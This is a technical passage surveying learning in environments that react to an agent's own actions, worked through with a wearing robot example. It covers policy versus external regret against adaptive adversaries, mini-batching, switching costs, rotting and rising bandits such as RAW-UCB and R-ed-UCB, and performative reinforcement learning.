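If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. With ε = 0.5, each sum must then be below 0.00125. If the influence of an event halves at every step, with M_t = N_t = 2^(−t), ten steps of history are enough. If it fades as 1/t², the formula gives about 800 steps. If it fades only as 1/t, the sums are infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

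The theorem also doesn't cover events with permanent effects, such as the closure of a bridge. That case is usually easy to handle by adding one entry to the state that records whether the bridge is closed. Long-lasting effects are harder to handle when they can't be summarized so briefly.

### The robot that can walk or run

Chandak and colleagues use a robot that wears itself out to show what happens when an agent treats a z it can move as one it can't. Each day the robot earns a reward of 8 if it walks to do its task, or 10 if it runs. Running wears the motors, which lowers all later rewards for both gaits by a small factor. They don't specify the factor, so suppose each run multiplies all later rewards by 0.99 and the robot works for 100 days.

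Here z is a multiplier that starts at 1. Walking earns 8z and leaves z alone. Running earns 10z and changes z to 0.99z. If the robot always walks, it earns 8 × 100 = 800. If it always runs, it earns

10(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ⋯ + 0.99⁹⁹) = 1,000(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 634.

The best plan uses both gaits. Let v_k be the most that an unworn robot can earn in its last k days, with v₀ = 0. Then

v_k = max(8 + v_{k−1}, 10 + 0.99 v_{k−1}).

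Running earns 2 more than walking today but reduces everything the robot could still earn afterwards by 1%, so it is worthwhile only if that future total is below 200. Near the end, the robot should therefore run every day, which earns v_k = 1,000(1 − 0.99^k) over the last k days. This is about 198 for k = 22 and 206 for k = 23, so the robot should run when 22 or fewer days remain after today and walk when more remain. It walks for 77 days and runs for the last 23, earning 616 + 206 ≈ 822.

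Wear scales both sides of this comparison equally, so the same rule applies to a worn robot. The robot needs to know that running lowers z and by how much, but not the current value of z.

The robot also has to give enough weight to future rewards. If the work never ends and the robot discounts later rewards by γ, always walking is worth 8/(1 − γ) and always running is worth 10/(1 − 0.99γ). Walking is better only if γ is above about 0.96. With γ = 0.9, the robot would run every day even with a perfect model of its own wear.

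A *tracking method* follows whichever policy is currently best and treats all change as exogenous. On any given day running earns 10z and walking earns 8z, so the method runs every day. Running is the better choice for each day taken separately, but from day 24 the method earns less per day than a robot that has always walked, and on day 100 it earns about 3.7.

Learning faster makes this worse because the damage reaches its full rate sooner. While the method is still trying both gaits equally often, z falls by about 0.5% a day. The decline speeds up to 1% a day once the method has learned that running is the best action for today.

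Better forecasting doesn't help either if the method still treats the decline as external. Suppose it has correctly measured that rewards fall by 1% a day. It forecasts a total reward of 634 for 100 days of running, which is what it will get. It applies the same decline to walking and forecasts 507, when the true figure is 800. It therefore keeps running, which confirms its forecast for running but never tests the wrong forecast for walking.

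### When a larger state is not enough

In principle, the remedy is to include z in the state and use a standard method to learn that walking preserves z. This works well if the company can observe z and has a steady supply of new robots, because each robot's working life is then one episode of a stationary problem. It works less well with only one robot, because there is then only one episode.

One obstacle is that the agent may not observe z. Motors don't always have a wear gauge, and Chandak and colleagues point out that past observations often aren't enough to infer a hidden variable without further assumptions, even in a stationary environment. An agent that could infer z would still need to know how well each policy does at values of z it hasn't encountered, such as a level of wear that no robot has reached.

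Hidden exogenous variables also cause trouble, because the agent may have to explore to observe them. Maran and colleagues' agent needs no exploration because it observes the exogenous state whatever it does. But a robot that can detect ice only by driving onto the hill has to return occasionally to check whether the ice has melted, even though its visits don't affect the ice.

Agent-induced change may also be irreversible, so an experiment can permanently reduce the agent's later rewards. If the walking robot tries one run on its first day to see what happens, it gains 2 and loses 1% of the roughly 814 it could otherwise have earned afterwards, a net loss of about 6. If daily rewards are noisy, one run won't reveal a 1% effect, and each further run does more permanent damage. By contrast, the robot can learn how visible ice comes and goes without losing any reward.

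The agent may never encounter the same value of the hidden variable z twice, since it can't return to an earlier date. Chandak and colleagues give the example of healthcare, where public health has only one history and no one can rerun it under a different treatment policy.

To learn from a single history, Chandak and colleagues assume that conditions always change by the same rule, even if the conditions never repeat. Specifically, they assume that one can predict the distribution of a policy's next performance from its recent performance and the policy the agent runs now. The walking and running robot satisfies this because every run cuts rewards by 1% however worn the motors are. Each run is another sample of the same rule, even though z never returns to an earlier value. The assumption fails for a motor that wears with no visible effect until it breaks, because past performance doesn't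 help predict the failure.

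## Measuring performance when the environment reacts

A robot that runs every day uses the gait with the higher reward each day, yet after 100 days its total reward is 166 lower than that of a robot that always walks. The standard measure of performance is *regret*, the shortfall in total reward against the best fixed choice in hindsight. We can calculate the fixed choice's total reward in two ways, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether this robot did well.

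### External regret

Most of the theory comes from *online learning*, in which a player chooses an action in each of T rounds and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Researchers call whatever sets the losses the *adversary*, even if it is a natural process such as the weather. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round t as f_t(X₁, …, X_t), where X₁, …, X_t are the player's actions. If the adversary is *oblivious*, like ice on the hill, the loss depends only on the current action X_t. If it is *adaptive*, like motor wear, the loss can also depend on any earlier action.

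*External regret* is

max_y E[Σ_t (f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y))].

The formula keeps the player's real history, replaces only the current action with y, and adds up the differences. Against an oblivious adversary, this sum compares the player's actual result with the result of always playing y. If a robot delivers 60 parcels late over an icy winter and would have delivered 45 late by always taking the main road, its external regret is 15. The ice would have been the same either way, so the robot could really have delivered only 45 late.

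When running wears the motors, external regret is lower for the robot that earns less. The robot that always runs earns 634. Walking each day on the same worn motors would have earned 507, so its external regret is zero. The robot that always walks earns 800, but running each day on its unworn motors would have earned 1,000, so its external regret is 200. No robot could have earned that 1,000, because running would have worn the motors.

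An algorithm can even get low external regret by making every alternative worse, which Arora and colleagues describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the player takes a certain action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. A player that keeps repeating this action loses 1 in almost every round, but every alternative is assigned the same loss in those rounds, so the player's regret stays constant.

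### Policy regret

Their alternative, *policy regret*, gives the fixed choice its own history:

E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

The second term is the loss the player would have had by choosing y from the start, including the effects of every reaction to y. By this measure, the robot that always runs has a regret of 166 and the robot that always walks has none. Always running is *performatively stable*, because it is the best policy for the motors it produces, but it is not *performatively optimal*. Against an oblivious adversary, the two kinds of regret are equal.

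Policy regret still depends on which alternatives we allow. If they include walking for 77 days and then running, which earns 822, the robot that always walks has a policy regret of 22.

### Why no algorithm can always succeed

A player is usually said to be learning if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many algorithms guarantee sublinear external regret, but Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

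In the counterexample, the environment reacts only to the player's first action. The player has two actions, A and B, and chooses the first one at random with equal probability. The first round has no loss. If the player began with A, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and if it began with B, it loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds the expected loss is 0.5 × 999 = 499.5. Always playing B would have given zero loss, so the expected policy regret is also 499.5. The external regret is zero because, given the first action actually played, A and B have the same loss in every round.

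Changing the algorithm doesn't help. With k actions, every algorithm has some action that it plays first with probability at least 1/k, and an adversary can penalize that opening choice in every later round. The policy regret is then at least (T − 1)/k. The player makes this choice before it has any information, so learning can't prevent the loss.

Reactions to later choices can be just as harmful. EXP3, a standard algorithm, picks actions at random and shifts probability towards those with lower losses. If the adversary sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it, the probabilities even out, and with two actions EXP3's average loss is about 0.5 per round. Sticking to either action would have brought the average loss down towards zero.

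### Bounded memory and mini-batching

These examples rely on an adversary that can react to the distant past. An adversary has *memory m* if its losses depend only on the current action and the m before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0. For any finite m, Arora and colleagues show how to turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret. Their method, *mini-batching*, works as follows:

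1. Choose a batch length τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each batch, get an action from the original algorithm.
3. Play that action for all τ rounds without updating the algorithm.
4. Give the algorithm one number, the average loss over the batch, and let it update. Then start the next batch.

If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

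τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

- **τR(T/τ)** is the cost of learning. The original algorithm makes only T/τ choices, and each one counts for τ rounds.
- **Tm/τ** is the cost of leftover reactions. In the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary may still be responding to the previous batch's action, which can distort the comparison by up to 1 per round. After that it has only the current action to respond to, so the losses are exactly what constant play would have produced. There are T/τ batches.
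- **τ** covers an incomplete batch at the end.

In a *bandit* problem, the player learns the loss of the action it chose but not of the others. Good bandit algorithms have external regret of order √J. If we take R(J) = √J for simplicity, the first term is √(Tτ), which grows with the batch length τ, while Tm/τ shrinks. Setting τ = T^(1/3) makes both of order T^(2/3). With a million rounds and m = 1, each batch has 100 rounds and the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. The unbatched algorithm's bound against an oblivious adversary would be 1,000.

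The bound for EXP3 with k actions is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. The player can run the method without knowing m, but the guarantee weakens as m grows.

Mini-batching succeeds by adapting more slowly, whereas a tracking method tries to switch as soon as another action looks better. In a reactive environment, a brief trial of an action mostly measures the environment's reaction to the player's earlier actions.

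### The price of switching

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3). Work on *switching costs*, a simple case of memory 1, settled the question. In this setting, the player loses an extra 1 whenever it changes its action. For example, website visitors may get annoyed when the content keeps changing, and investors pay fees when they change strategy.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved a lower bound on regret of order T^(2/3), but its losses could drift outside the range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the bound for losses that stay in that range. It showed that, up to logarithmic factors, every bandit algorithm with switching costs has regret of at least order k^(1/3)T^(2/3) on some sequence of losses, which matches the upper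 bound from mini-batching.

In both constructions, all the actions' losses follow the same random walk, except that one action's loss is always lower by a small gap. A player that stays on one action observes only the walk, so it has to switch to learn anything about the gap. Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds and the gap is T^(−1/3) = 0.01. Never finding the better action results in an extra loss of up to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Finding it takes roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which also add 10,000 to the loss. Both figures equal T^(2/3).

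An ordinary random walk would drift too far over a million rounds, so Dekel and colleagues add each random step to a specific earlier value. For example, the value in round 180 is the value in round 176 plus a random step. No value is then the sum of more than 20 steps, and a player who stays on one action still learns very little.

They also prove that any algorithm with external regret of order √T can be made to switch in nearly a constant fraction of rounds. An algorithm that handles exogenous change very well can therefore do very badly when each switch adds to its loss.

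If the player learns every action's loss after each round, it can keep regret to order √T despite switching costs, but this does not extend to adversaries with memory in general. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, found an adversary with memory 1 that forces a regret of nearly T^(2/3) even with this feedback. The adversary assigns the loss for each action one round late, so all the losses the player sees include the loss from its previous action and don't reveal what the other actions would have led to.

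### From single actions to policies

In reinforcement learning the player chooses a policy, and the environment may react to the whole policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, give the example of a government that sets taxes and citizens who move to wherever the rates suit them. They model this as a *Markov game*, an MDP in which an opponent also acts. Let V(π, μ) be the learner's expected return in an episode when it uses policy π and the opponent uses μ. If the opponent answers the learner's policies so far with f_t(π₁, …, π_t), the policy regret over T episodes is

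max_π Σ_t [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t))].

Sublinear regret is again impossible if the opponent has unbounded memory. Bounded memory was enough for bandits, but it is not enough here. If the opponent's rule for responding can change arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed to learn can be exponential in the size of the problem, even when the opponent ignores the learner.

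An opponent's response can be too hard to learn even if it follows a fixed rule and depends only on the current policy. The opponent may respond in unrelated ways to two policies that differ in a single state, so the learner has to try every policy. With 10 states, 5 steps per episode and 2 actions, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is *consistent*, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. In the example, the learner then has at most 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses to learn. If the opponent's rule is also fixed and has bounded memory, their algorithms achieve policy regret of order √T.

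This is better than the bandit rate of T^(2/3) because the assumptions are stronger. The bandit lower bound relies on losses that keep drifting, whereas here the transitions, the rewards and the opponent's rule are fixed. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner plays each trial policy for a while and discards the first episodes, much as in mini-batching. The bound for that case also grows as the rarest reachable situation gets rarer. If the learner meets some situation in only one episode in 10,000, the main term is 100 times larger.

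They argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, but it seems to rule out most opponents that plan ahead. For example, a rival courier deciding whether to enter the narrow lane now may care where the robot will go in an hour. If the robot changes only its later route, the rival's best move now can also change, which violates consistency.

*Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends the √T rate to problems with too many states to list. It assumes a bound on the *Eluder dimension*, which roughly measures how many times a learner can mispredict before its past observations let it predict the rest.

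Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtained the same rate for a learner that can't see the full state. For a fixed problem, the bound is of order √(d_E T) up to logarithmic factors, where d_E is the Eluder dimension. A lower bound of the same order holds even when observations reveal everything and the opponent never reacts. The main assumptions are:

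- The opponent follows a fixed rule that depends on the learner's last m policies.
- Small changes in the learner's policy, as they would appear to the opponent, cause only small changes in the response.
- Any difference in the environment's dynamics shows up within a limited number of observations.
- The true environment and the true response rule are among the models that the learner considers.

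The algorithm picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes while the opponent settles, discards the data from them, and then collects data for up to twice as many episodes as in the previous round of learning. It stops collecting early if the data contradict the model. This test is essential because without it, the algorithm has a policy regret of at least T/4 on a problem Arora constructs that meets all the assumptions.

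These results concern how much data a learner needs, not how much computation. The 2024 algorithms search through every policy, and planning in a partially observable problem is intractable in general even when the model is known.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is sometimes impossible for an algorithm to keep both kinds of regret low. In the paper's example, the reward depends on the last three actions. Repeating the same action three times earns 0.5. Changing after two equal actions earns more, but the player earns nothing whenever the previous two actions differ.

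Their proof sketch sets the reward for changing at 1, which leaves a loophole. The sequence A, A, B, B, A, A, … earns 1 every second round, as much on average as never changing, and has neither kind of regret. A reward of 0.9 closes the loophole. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring the first few, the results are then:

| Sequence | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 500 | 400 | 0 |
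| A, B, A, B, … | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| A, A, B, B, … | 450 | −100 | 50 |

Each change gains the player 0.4 immediately but then loses at least 0.5, so a player with sublinear policy regret can change only rarely. But during any long run of A, B would have looked better by 0.4 in every round, so the external regret is linear.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar conflict in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each per round. Their external regret is linear because defecting would have earned more against each act of cooperation. Two players who minimize external regret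 end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round.

The conflict disappears if the opponent hardly reacts. Arora and colleagues prove that when both players use *stable* algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves has little effect on its next move. EXP3 is stable because it adjusts its probabilities slowly. Tit-for-tat is unstable, as is a rival that matches every price cut the next day.

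### How long do reactions last?

Bounded memory is plausible for some user reactions. A listener who has heard a song too often this week may enjoy it again next month. Arora also covers reactions that fade gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff. If the influence of past policies shrinks by 10% per episode, then over 10,000 episodes the learner has to discard about 100 episodes after each change of policy. If it shrinks by 1%, the learner has to discard about 1,000. But a user who cancels a subscription after a bad first day may never come back, which is essentially the counterexample in which the first action decides everything.

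Performance is harder to measure in markets. Suppose a company's rival cuts its prices today if either company cut prices yesterday. The rival looks back only one day, but a single price cut starts an endless price war because each day's low price triggers the next. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a player with a short memory can carry old information forward through its own actions.

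They assume instead that the influence of old events on a player's choices decays exponentially. This excludes the endless price war, but it can also exclude much else. The guarantee for one of their efficient algorithms requires a decay parameter of at most 1/8 with two players. At that value, no history can change the probability of an action by more than a factor of 8/7. Pure tit-for-tat, which goes from certain cooperation to certain defection, is far outside this limit. The results for Markov games also assume a fixed rule for responding, but traders learn, so their rule changes over time.

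Irreversible damage violates the bounded-memory assumption. Motors that wore down in the first week are still worn in the last, so mini-batching gives the running robot no guarantee. Regular repairs would restore the guarantee in principle. If the company replaces the motors every 30 days, today's reward depends on at most the last 30 days of choices. But with one choice a day, batches of 300 days and the optimistic assumption that R(J) = √J, the regret bound would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, to fall to 0.2 per day, which is still a fifth of the largest possible daily loss.

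## Choices that lose value with time or with use

When a robot wears out its motors, the damage affects everything it does afterwards, which makes agent-induced change hard to compare with exogenous change. The comparison is much simpler in *multi-armed bandit* problems, which have no states, only K actions called *arms*. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and receives a noisy reward.

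Let μ_i(t, n) be the expected reward of arm i in round t if the player has already pulled it n times. An arm is *restless* if this value depends only on t, so that it changes exogenously, and *rested* if it depends only on n, so that it changes in response to executed actions. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. News content is a restless arm because it goes out of date whether or not a website shows it. A music genre is a rested arm because a listener gets bored with it when a service keeps recommending it.

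If rewards can only fall, the best plan for both restless and rested arms is to always pull the arm with the highest expected reward now. This is obvious for restless arms, since the player can't affect them. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, prove it for rested arms. Each rested arm is like a stack of rewards with the largest on top, and only pulling that arm removes anything from its stack. The best possible total from T pulls is the sum of the T largest rewards in all the stacks, and a player gets it by always taking the largest reward on top. This plan doesn't work for the robot that can walk or run, because running also lowers the reward for walking.

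Suppose folk music always gives a reward of 0.5 per play, while jazz gives 1 for its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 after that. Over 30,000 rounds, playing only folk earns 15,000 and playing only jazz earns 16,500. Playing jazz 7,500 times and then switching to folk earns 18,750. Regret in this section is therefore the shortfall from the best sequence of pulls, not from the best single arm.

### Why forgetting wastes data on rested arms

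Many algorithms for restless arms use a *sliding window*, which discards every sample older than a set number of rounds. Suppose jazz has fallen to 0.4, folk earns 0.5, and the service needs about 80 plays of jazz to be fairly sure that jazz is worse than folk. If the window covers 1,000 rounds, the service must repeat this test about 30 times in 30,000 rounds. Those 2,400 plays lose 0.1 each, or 240 in total. If the service kept its old samples, it would need only one test and would lose 8.

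If jazz is a rested arm, the repeated tests are pointless, because its value can't change while nobody plays it. But suppose jazz is restless, and a festival raises its value to 0.9 at the halfway point, with 15,000 rounds left. A service that never tries jazz again loses 0.4 per round, or 6,000 in total. A service with the sliding window detects the change within about 1,000 rounds and loses at most about 400 before it switches.

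The age of a sample from a rested arm is the number of times the player has pulled that arm since, not the number of rounds since. Levine and colleagues based their algorithm, SWA, on this idea. It averages each arm's last M rewards, however many rounds ago they came, and pulls the arm with the highest average.

They tested a version of SWA that doesn't need to know T on the folk and jazz problem above, with noise of variance 0.2. They compared it with UCB1, which weights all samples equally, and with two algorithms for restless arms, sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB, which gradually reduces the weight of old samples. SWA had lower regret than all three in each of the 100 runs, even though they had tuned the forgetting rates of the restless-arm algorithms by grid search.

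In this test the restless algorithms beat UCB1. They lost that advantage on two other problems with ten arms, where rewards fell in small steps every 100 pulls. When all rewards fell towards zero, sliding-window UCB beat UCB1 in only 15 of 100 runs, so discarding old rewards by age was usually worse than keeping them all. SWA beat all three algorithms in at least 97 of 100 runs on both problems.

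### One algorithm for both kinds of decay

These results suggested that rested and restless decay need different algorithms. Seznec and colleagues showed that one algorithm, RAW-UCB, can handle both. The name stands for "Rotting Adaptive Window Upper Confidence Bound", and *rotting* means that rewards never rise. After pulling each arm once, it repeats these steps in every round t:

1. For each arm and each possible window h, average the last h rewards from that arm. The window can be any length from 1 to the number of times the player has pulled the arm.
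2. Add a margin for noise, c(h) = √(2ασ² log t / h), where σ measures the noise and α is a setting that controls how cautious the algorithm is.
3. Take the lowest of these sums as the arm's index.
4. Pull the arm with the highest index.

Suppose that in round 1,000 an arm has earned 0.9 in each of its first 400 pulls and 0.4 in each of its last 100. With σ = 0.2 and α = 4, the margin is about 1.49/√h. The index then depends on these windows:

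| Window h | Average reward | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

A short window contains too little data, and a long one includes rewards from before the drop. The window of 100, which starts just after the drop, gives the lowest sum, so the algorithm finds the right window without a separate test for changes.

Taking the lowest sum is safe only because rewards can't rise. This means an arm's next expected reward is no higher than the average of its expected rewards over any past window. Once the algorithm adds the margin for noise, every sum is very likely to be an upper bound on the next expected reward, and the lowest sum is the tightest bound. This holds whether the arm's reward fell because of pulls or because time passed. If an arm looked bad when the player last tried it, it can't have improved since,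 so the player doesn't need to check it again.

For rested arms, RAW-UCB has regret of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate even for arms that never change. FEWA, an earlier algorithm from *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018), achieves the same rate. The guarantee for SWA is weaker, of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). With 10 arms and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, √(KT) is about 3,200 and K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 21,500.

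For restless arms, regret is of order √(ΥKT) if the rewards are constant except at a few breakpoints that divide the T rounds into Υ stretches. It is of order (VKT²)^(1/3) if the rewards can change at any time within a variation budget V. Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. RAW-UCB can be run without knowing T, Υ, V or whether the arms are rested or restless.

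### Tests on simulated and real decay

Seznec and colleagues simulated rested decay with two arms over 10,000 rounds. One arm always had an expected reward of 0. The other started at L/2 and dropped to −L/2 after 2,500 pulls, with L ranging from 0.001 to 10. Over 2,000 runs, RAW-UCB had about a quarter of FEWA's regret when both used α = 4. With tuned settings, their average regrets were much closer, but FEWA's results varied more.

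Exp3.S, an algorithm for restless arms, did very badly when the drop was large. In this test it pulled every arm at random at least 1% of the time, so it kept returning to the arm that had collapsed. GLR-UCB, which looks for changes and restarts its averages when it finds one, did well for values of L between 0.1 and 4. The researchers had turned off its random exploration, which helps only when rewards can rise.

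The experiment on restless decay used a record of clicks on Yahoo's front page in May 2009. People clicked on news less and less between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each article's click rate was estimated over these twelve hours, and the algorithms were run 500 times on each of eight nights. With α = 1.4, the value chosen on the rested problem, RAW-UCB consistently beat Exp3.S. It did about as well as GLR-UCB, which requires T in advance and took roughly ten times as long to run.

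The real click rates did not fall steadily, so RAW-UCB can evidently tolerate some violation of its main assumption. The evidence for rested decay is weaker because it comes from a simulation with only two arms and a single drop.

### Arms that improve only after investment

RAW-UCB's guarantees no longer hold if rewards can rise. Other algorithms can still learn with restless arms, but they have to keep checking arms that look bad. Seznec and colleagues quote a result showing that if an algorithm has regret R on some problem with two unchanging arms, its regret is at least T/(22R) on some problem with two breakpoints, provided T is large enough. In the second problem, the worse arm becomes the better one for a while, at a time when the algorithm rarely pulls it. The lower the algorithm's regret on the unchanging problem, the higher this lower bound. Checking more often limits the regret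 caused by changes, and total regret can still grow more slowly than T if there are few enough of them.

Checking a rested arm's current value doesn't show how that value would change with use. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between restless and rested arms with a trainer who picks athletes for competitions and a researcher who chooses between optimization algorithms. The athletes all improve in training whether or not the trainer picks them, so one competition shows how good an athlete is now. An optimization algorithm makes progress only while the researcher runs it, so a brief trial doesn't show how good its result would be after a longer run.

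Suppose a player has 1,000 rounds and arm A always earns 0.5 per pull. Arm B earns nothing for its first 250 pulls. After that, it earns either 1 per pull or nothing, and the player can't tell which until it has made those 250 pulls.

- **If B improves**, always pulling B earns 750 and always pulling A earns 500. A player that doesn't invest has regret of 250.
- **If B never improves**, always pulling A earns 500. A player that invests has regret of 125.

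The player minimizes its worst-case expected regret by investing with probability 2/3, which makes that regret about 83 in either case. Stopping partway increases the regret, because the player loses what it has already invested and learns nothing.

A fixed investment of 250 pulls would become negligible over a long enough period, but if the investment can take a quarter of any period, the player loses a twelfth of T however long it plays. Metelli and colleagues prove more generally that for every algorithm there is a problem with two rising rested arms on which its regret is at least γT/12, rounded down, where γ is the largest increase allowed between pulls. The example has γ = 1 and reaches this bound.

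### What extra assumptions recover

A natural assumption is *diminishing returns*, meaning that each pull improves an arm by no more than the previous one did. This rules out arm B, whose reward jumps after 250 pulls with no improvement. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) proves that even under this assumption, every algorithm has regret of at least T/64 on some problem. An arm's reward can rise in a straight line for T/2 pulls and then either level off or keep rising. Both curves have diminishing returns, and the player can't tell them apart without pulling that arm in a large share of the rounds.

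Learning becomes possible if improvements shrink fast enough. The algorithm in both papers, R-ed-UCB, extends each arm's latest improvement in a straight line. If an arm earned 0.30 on its tenth pull, 0.02 more than on its ninth, then its index in round 30 is 0.30 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.70. With diminishing returns, the arm can't do better than this by its thirtieth pull. (With noisy rewards, the algorithm averages over recent pulls and adds a margin.)

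If the nth improvement in an arm's reward is at most 1/n^c, the regret bound with noisy rewards is of order T^(2/3) for c above 3/2 and T^(1/c) for c between 1 and 3/2, up to logarithmic factors. For c of 1 or less, the bound is of order T and so guarantees nothing. Fiandri and colleagues also prove that, with noise, regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable even in the easiest class of rising problems they consider, whereas regret of order √T is achievable for rested arms whose rewards fall.

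R-ed-UCB had the lowest regret in an experiment on choosing among seven learning algorithms that classified film reviews. On a simulated problem with 15 arms, it came second to sliding-window Thompson sampling, which was designed for restless arms and has no guarantee for this case. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) partly explains this result. The window discards old rewards that make an improving arm look worse than it is, but the best window length depends on the problem.

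Other researchers accept that regret may be linear and instead try to guarantee a fraction of the best possible reward. According to *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024), no algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/√k of that reward with k arms and diminishing returns, or roughly a tenth with 100 arms. A randomized algorithm achieves this fraction, up to a constant factor, if it knows the best arm's maximum reward in advance.

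*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) improves the fraction to about 1/k^(β/(1+β)) when every arm reaches at least (t/T)^β of its final reward by its tth pull. With β = 0.5, an arm reaches at least half its final reward in the first quarter of its pulls, and the fraction for 100 arms rises to between a fifth and a quarter, again ignoring constants. The algorithm picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it while its reward stays above a rising threshold. If the reward falls below the threshold, it abandons the arm for good and picks another.

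The best threshold depends on β, which the player may not know. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, shows that the player can instead use records of similar past problems to choose a threshold that does well on average.

### When the driver can be ignored

The table shows how the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows with T, ignoring logarithmic factors and holding the number of arms and the amount of restless change fixed.

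| | Restless arms | Rested arms |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only fall | √T with a fixed number of breakpoints; T^(2/3) with a fixed variation budget | √T |
| Rewards may rise | The same rates, but the player has to keep checking bad arms | T, unless improvements shrink fast enough |

An engineer can use RAW-UCB without knowing whether time or use lowers the rewards, as long as rewards only fall and the drop from any single pull is bounded. Three other conditions, which are easy to overlook, must also hold.

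First, the arms must be all rested or all restless. Suppose a website has 1,000 rounds and two items. A news story earns 0.5 per showing for the first 500 rounds and nothing afterwards. A song earns 1 per play, but the listener may tire of it completely after 500 plays. If the listener will tire of it, the website should show the story for the first 500 rounds and then play the song, which earns 750, while playing the song first earns only 500. If the listener never tires of it, the website should play only the song and earn 1,000. The website can't tell which case is true during the first 500 rounds, so whatever it does, its expected regret is at least 125 in one of them. Seznec and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss of T/8, where T is the number of rounds, so mixed change can be impossible to learn even when each kind is easy by itself.

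Second, there must be few arms relative to the number of rounds. *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) studies rested arms in unlimited supply, with starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each pull can lower an arm's value by up to ρ, so the player has to keep searching for fresh arms as the good ones wear out. The lowest possible regret is of order ρ^(1/3)T or √T, whichever is larger. With a million rounds and ρ of one in a million, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for arms that never change.

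Third, pulling an arm must not affect the others, and an arm must not recover while it isn't being pulled. A listener who tires of one jazz album may also tire of similar albums, and may enjoy them all again after a month without jazz. Seznec and colleagues note that earlier work on boredom and recovery from it had to use a more general reinforcement learning model, whose state can include recent recommendations.

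## Environments that respond to the deployed policy

Some environments respond to the deployed policy. For example, shops may split their orders to suit a robot's announced rule. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) describes this response as a function from policies to environments. When a company deploys policy π, its robot faces an MDP M(π), whose transition function P_π and reward function r_π depend on π. The states and actions stay the same.

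The function never changes. If the company deploys the same policy again, it gets the same environment, so the environment changes only when the policy does. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) points out that theory for nonstationary environments, by contrast, typically limits the total amount of change, for example with a variation budget, and assumes that this amount doesn't depend on the policy.

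### Predictions that change what they predict

The idea comes from work on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls predictions that affect the outcome they predict *performative*. A model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and its *performative risk* is its average error on that data.

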